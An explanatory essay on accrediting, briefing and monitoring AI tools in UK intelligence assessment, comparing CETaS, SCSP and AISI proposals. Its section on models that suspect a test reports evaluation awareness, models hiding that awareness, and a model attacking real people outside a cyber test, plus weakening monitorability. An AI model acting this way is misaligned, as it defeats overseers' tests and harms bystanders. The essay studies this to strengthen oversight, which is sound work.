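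This answer works if the full metrics reach the analyst who writes the assessment. They may be lost at the second step of the reduction, if a collection agency sends an assessment body only a figure for "accuracy", from which the analyst there cannot work out the precision. Agencies could avoid this by always passing on precision and recall, with an estimate of how common the target is in the material being searched.

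Even precision does not show whether a foreign state is interfering in the election, which is what the minister wants to know. A campaign may be almost certain to exist even if any one flagged account is unlikely to be hostile. To judge who runs the campaign, the analyst needs evidence from outside the classifier. After a check by hand, the analyst might write in the main text that a coordinated campaign is almost certain and that a foreign state is likely to be behind it. The analyst might add that AI identified the accounts, that it probably missed some, and that confidence is moderate because the system was trained on last year's campaign.

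## Who is responsible for AI-enriched intelligence, and how should systems be checked?

An analyst who tells a minister that a classifier probably missed some accounts is vouching for software that another organisation may have built and run. Hughes and colleagues hold the assessment side responsible for judging the model's metrics and limits, so an assessment body can't excuse a bad judgement by saying that a collection agency supplied the score.

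They are less clear about who within that body is responsible. In their executive summary they give the duty to the "intelligence function" that produces the assessment, but in their conclusion they give it to the individual analyst. An analyst can read an error rate, but usually can't commission a test or make another agency disclose where its training data came from. It makes more sense to hold the organisation responsible, because analysts who bear the duty alone may take the blame for failures they had no power to prevent.

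An organisation checking a model needs information from whoever built it. Hughes and colleagues suggest model cards, standard records of a model's training data, intended use and limitations. A commercial developer may want to keep some of this secret, and an agency may be unwilling to reveal how it collected the data. In that case the analyst could treat the model like a human source of unknown reliability, lower the confidence rating and explain why.

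Hughes and colleagues divide the supporting work among several bodies:

| Body | Proposed duty |
|---|---|
| PHIA | Write guidance on describing AI's limitations and on when to mention AI; help set the principles for accrediting systems |
| UK Intelligence Assessment Academy | Find out what training analysts need, then develop it with the assessment bodies |
| Joint Intelligence Organisation and National Security Secretariat | Coordinate expert briefings for decision-makers |
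| Technical authorities in the intelligence community and wider government | Supply the expertise to test and accredit systems |

PHIA's guidance would give analysts a standard vocabulary for describing a model's performance and the uncertainty in its output. It would add to the existing analytical standards without duplicating them, and PHIA would revise it as officials became more familiar with AI.

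### Training and briefings

Hughes and colleagues want analysts to learn how to question a model, interpret its answers and challenge them, partly by experimenting in simulations. They leave the details to the Academy's study of training needs. Ellison, an intelligence studies academic at the University of Lancashire, wrote in a June 2026 essay that many analysts still lack the understanding to judge what AI tools are doing. The essay was not a survey, so it does not establish how common the problem is.

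Ellison thinks analysts don't need to know how to build or operate the tools, as long as they know what kinds of problem a tool can address, whether its training data resembles the material in front of them, and what its output represents. Otherwise, an analyst might mistake a description of past behaviour for a prediction, or a correlation for a cause. Ellison also warns against leaving these questions to specialists, who may have a commercial or professional interest in making the tools seem impressive.

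Hughes and colleagues propose basic briefings for ministers and senior officials on AI and how government checks it. Before a high-stakes meeting that depends on AI-enriched intelligence, officials could also attend a short expert briefing on the system's main limitations. The experts would come from the network of government chief scientific advisers and scientific advisory councils. One official in the tabletop exercise could not have made a policy decision "without prior expert discussion and assurance about the model".

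These expert briefings would be optional and held immediately before the meeting. That suits busy people, but a minister who learns of a serious weakness ten minutes before a decision has no time to ask for corroboration. Sending the main limitation with the papers the day before would allow more time for this, and would also reach anyone who skips the briefing.

Hughes and colleagues expect officials to want less assurance as they grow comfortable with AI-enriched intelligence, and think the briefings may eventually become unnecessary. But an official could grow comfortable after reading forty AI-enriched reports without incident and still know little about how reliable the models are, if nobody had gone back to check the judgements. Ellison notes that people familiar with digital technology may be more trusting and less critical of AI output.

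As a safeguard, the proposal would have government continuously assess the need for briefings and write guidance on when to offer them, rather than end them on a fixed date. Whether this is enough depends on what the assessors look at. If they ask officials whether they still want briefings, they will again be measuring officials' comfort with the system. They could instead check how often the system has been right on similar questions, whether the developer has changed it, and whether officials can name its main weakness. Briefings would then resume when a familiar model was updated, even if officials had become comfortable with it.

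### Two levels of approval

Officials in the exercise wanted someone with authority to vouch for the models, and one asked for "authoritative statements on the potential strengths and limitations of particular models". According to Hughes and colleagues, the intelligence agencies had detailed policies on using AI in April 2024, but the UK government had no agreed minimum technical standards for AI systems and no process for accrediting them.

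They propose assurance at two levels. A central programme would accredit systems that meet minimum requirements for robustness, security and transparency, and that come with a record of their biases and what developers have done about them. Each intelligence or assessment body would then decide whether to approve a system for a specific problem. The central programme would also accredit each body's process for making that decision.

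Suppose a system that transcribes and translates foreign speech goes to the central accreditors. It copes with background noise, runs on a secure network and has good documentation. Its record shows that it makes more mistakes on one regional dialect, and that its developers have reduced the difference but not eliminated it. The system meets the minimum requirements and passes.

One body wants to use the system to find which of several thousand hours of news broadcasts mention a particular port. The broadcasters use the standard language and repeat the name often, so a garbled sentence rarely matters, and the body approves the system. A second body wants to know whether a militia commander, speaking the dialect in a forty-second phone call, ordered an attack or described someone else's order. It tests the system on 200 calls that its linguists have already translated, and the system confuses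 who did what in 30 of them. The second body should refuse to use the system for this purpose, even though nothing is wrong with the central accreditation.

The second level exists to catch such failures. Dstl raises a similar question about analysts who use social media posts from one area to predict votes in another, since what is true of the first area may not be true of the second. Central accreditors can't test every combination of system and question, and the organisation asking the question usually knows the material best.

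That body may also be in a hurry to use the system, so someone needs to check its process. Hughes and colleagues don't specify what this check would involve. An accreditor could reasonably ask whether the body tests systems on material like its own, whether the testers are independent of the team that wants the tool, and whether they have ever rejected a system.

Independence is also a problem at the central level. PHIA would help set the requirements, but it is part of the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which writes assessments and would presumably use accredited systems. Some testers would come from the intelligence community that builds and uses the tools. This is hard to avoid because secrecy means few outsiders could examine the systems. Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees the Joint Intelligence Organisation, could ask how many systems the accreditors had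 rejected.

### Approval goes out of date

An approved system may no longer merit approval months later. Hughes and colleagues cite a finding that model performance fell in 91 per cent of cases, but an accreditor cannot use that figure to predict how far or how fast a particular system will decline. The figure also dates from 2022, before analysts had today's language models.

Hughes and colleagues call for continuous monitoring and periodic review, but their accreditation proposal sets no expiry date or retesting interval. They also mention continual learning, in which a system keeps updating itself from new data. This can correct for drift, but after a few months analysts are using a different model from the one the accreditors tested.

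Commercial developers change their models too. In 2024, SCSP expected developers to update generative models almost continuously, and advised agencies to plan and budget for several updates a year. If full accreditation takes six months, the accredited version could be obsolete before analysts receive it. A practical scheme would be to run a short set of tests on each new version and reserve full accreditation for major changes. Any system that uses the updated model's output would also need retesting, because Hughes and colleagues warn that errors can build up along a chain of models.

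Local bodies need enough labelled examples to notice a decline. Suppose a filter normally finds 90 per cent of relevant documents, and the body retests it on 20 documents it knows to be relevant. If the filter finds only 16, it may have got worse, but an unchanged filter would find 16 or fewer about 13 per cent of the time. If it finds only 160 out of 200, chance is not a plausible explanation. Small assessment bodies working on rare events may never have 200 examples, which is a good reason to share test collections.

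### Models that suspect a test

Accreditation also assumes that a system behaves in use as it did under test. That assumption is safe for a simple classifier on the same data, but less so for the most capable language models, especially when they work as agents that choose their own steps.

In December 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). One pre-release test, an alignment evaluation, examined whether Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 behaves as its developers intend. In 96 per cent of cases, the model considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

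A model can consider the possibility and still behave as it otherwise would, so the figure does not mean that 96 per cent of the results were misleading. Anthropic has more direct evidence from automated audits of Mythos 5.2, in which investigators examined the model's internal workings. In 43 per cent of the transcripts, they linked awareness of a test to a choice the model made, up from 36 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5. In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) quotes these results and objects that Anthropic barely estimated how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Without that estimate, an accreditor can't correct a test score for the effect of awareness.

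Reading what the model writes is not a reliable way to find out either. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, reports AISI tests in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations 72 per cent of the time and disclosed this in 11 per cent of interactions.

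If a model suspects it is being tested, its good behaviour is therefore weak evidence, but its bad behaviour still counts. During one of AISI's cyber security tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the task. AISI researchers recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The paper recommends that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. If a research agent opens files it has no permission to read, an accreditor should not pass it on the grounds that it may have guessed the files were fake.

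This problem is milder when intelligence bodies only want to know whether a translation is accurate, because they can compare it with a linguist's. Whether a model detects a test matters more when they are checking its conduct, such as whether an agent reports that it found no source or stays within the databases it may search. Local bodies can slip test questions into ordinary work, where a model has fewer clues that it is being tested. A central laboratory's tests are more likely to look artificial.

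The other protection is to monitor systems in use, which is also getting harder. Developers often use one language model to monitor another's actions and written reasoning. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report behind AISI's December findings, that many of the properties this monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than they expected. Hughes and colleagues called for continuous monitoring in 2024, mainly out of concern about bias and errors in a model's output. An intelligence body using agents would also have to monitor the steps they take to reach an answer.

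### What the UK government did next

The chair of the Joint Intelligence Committee and the director of GCHQ welcomed the 2024 report in its foreword as "groundbreaking". They agreed that questions of bias, robustness and source validation apply to AI as much as to traditional sources, but the foreword does not commit either organisation to the report's recommendations.

PHIA did not include the proposed guidance on AI in its 2025 standards. Individual assessment organisations may expand on the standards, so rules on AI could exist in internal documents. If each organisation wrote its own rules, government would still lack the common approach that Hughes and colleagues wanted for data that passes between organisations. Training courses and accreditation decisions could also exist without public announcement, so it is hard for outsiders to tell how much government has adopted.

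AISI's work resembles the accreditation proposal. According to the *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* of December 2025, AISI independently tests leading AI systems before and after deployment, and works closely with the National Cyber Security Centre and defence science agencies. But it tests for security risks and weak safeguards in models that companies release to everyone, so a model could do well in those tests and still be bad at summarising secret reports.

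AISI also does not issue the kind of approval Hughes and colleagues had in mind. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (October 2026), AISI said it aimed to develop good practice with AI companies that might later inform formal technical standards, and that it was not seeking to impose requirements on them. It presented this work as helping to deliver a commitment the Prime Minister made in September 2026. An intelligence body could use AISI's results as evidence at the central level, but would still have to test the system on its own problem.

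### The American and Australian proposals

In September 2024, SCSP published proposals for American and Australian intelligence analysis, developed with the Australian Strategic Policy Institute in workshops in both countries. Like Hughes and colleagues, SCSP called for new analytical standards, training and rigorous testing. It cites the 2022 CETaS report several times, so the agreement is not fully independent.

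SCSP is less definite about responsibility than Hughes and colleagues, who make the assessment side answerable for what AI does. It recommends updating the American analytical standards to settle how much of that responsibility analysts should bear. SCSP is usefully more specific about rechecking results. For high-risk assessments, it wants agencies to archive training data and settings so that someone can later test whether a system would reach the same result. It also proposes risk thresholds and explainability requirements that vary with the task, which would let agencies use simple tools without a long approval process.

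Some workshop participants from private companies thought that AI could reduce the layers of management review an assessment goes through. Several contributors came from companies that sell AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Palantir. Hughes and colleagues would instead add checks. A manager who rechecks sourcing that a model has already checked may waste time, but might also notice something that both the analyst and the model missed. Other workshop participants warned that agencies too often blame a lack of training when the tool is badly designed. The CETaS plan for training and briefings would not fix a badly designed tool.

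American intelligence agencies also have a common directive, *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence*, on governing the AI they develop, acquire or use. It comes from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence. SCSP wanted the US and Australia to go further and exchange test findings. Hughes and colleagues left AI-enriched intelligence from allies for future research, so their scheme does not cover a British assessment that depends on an American model. The British analyst would have to ask for the American test results, or lower the assessment's confidence rating if the results did not arrive.
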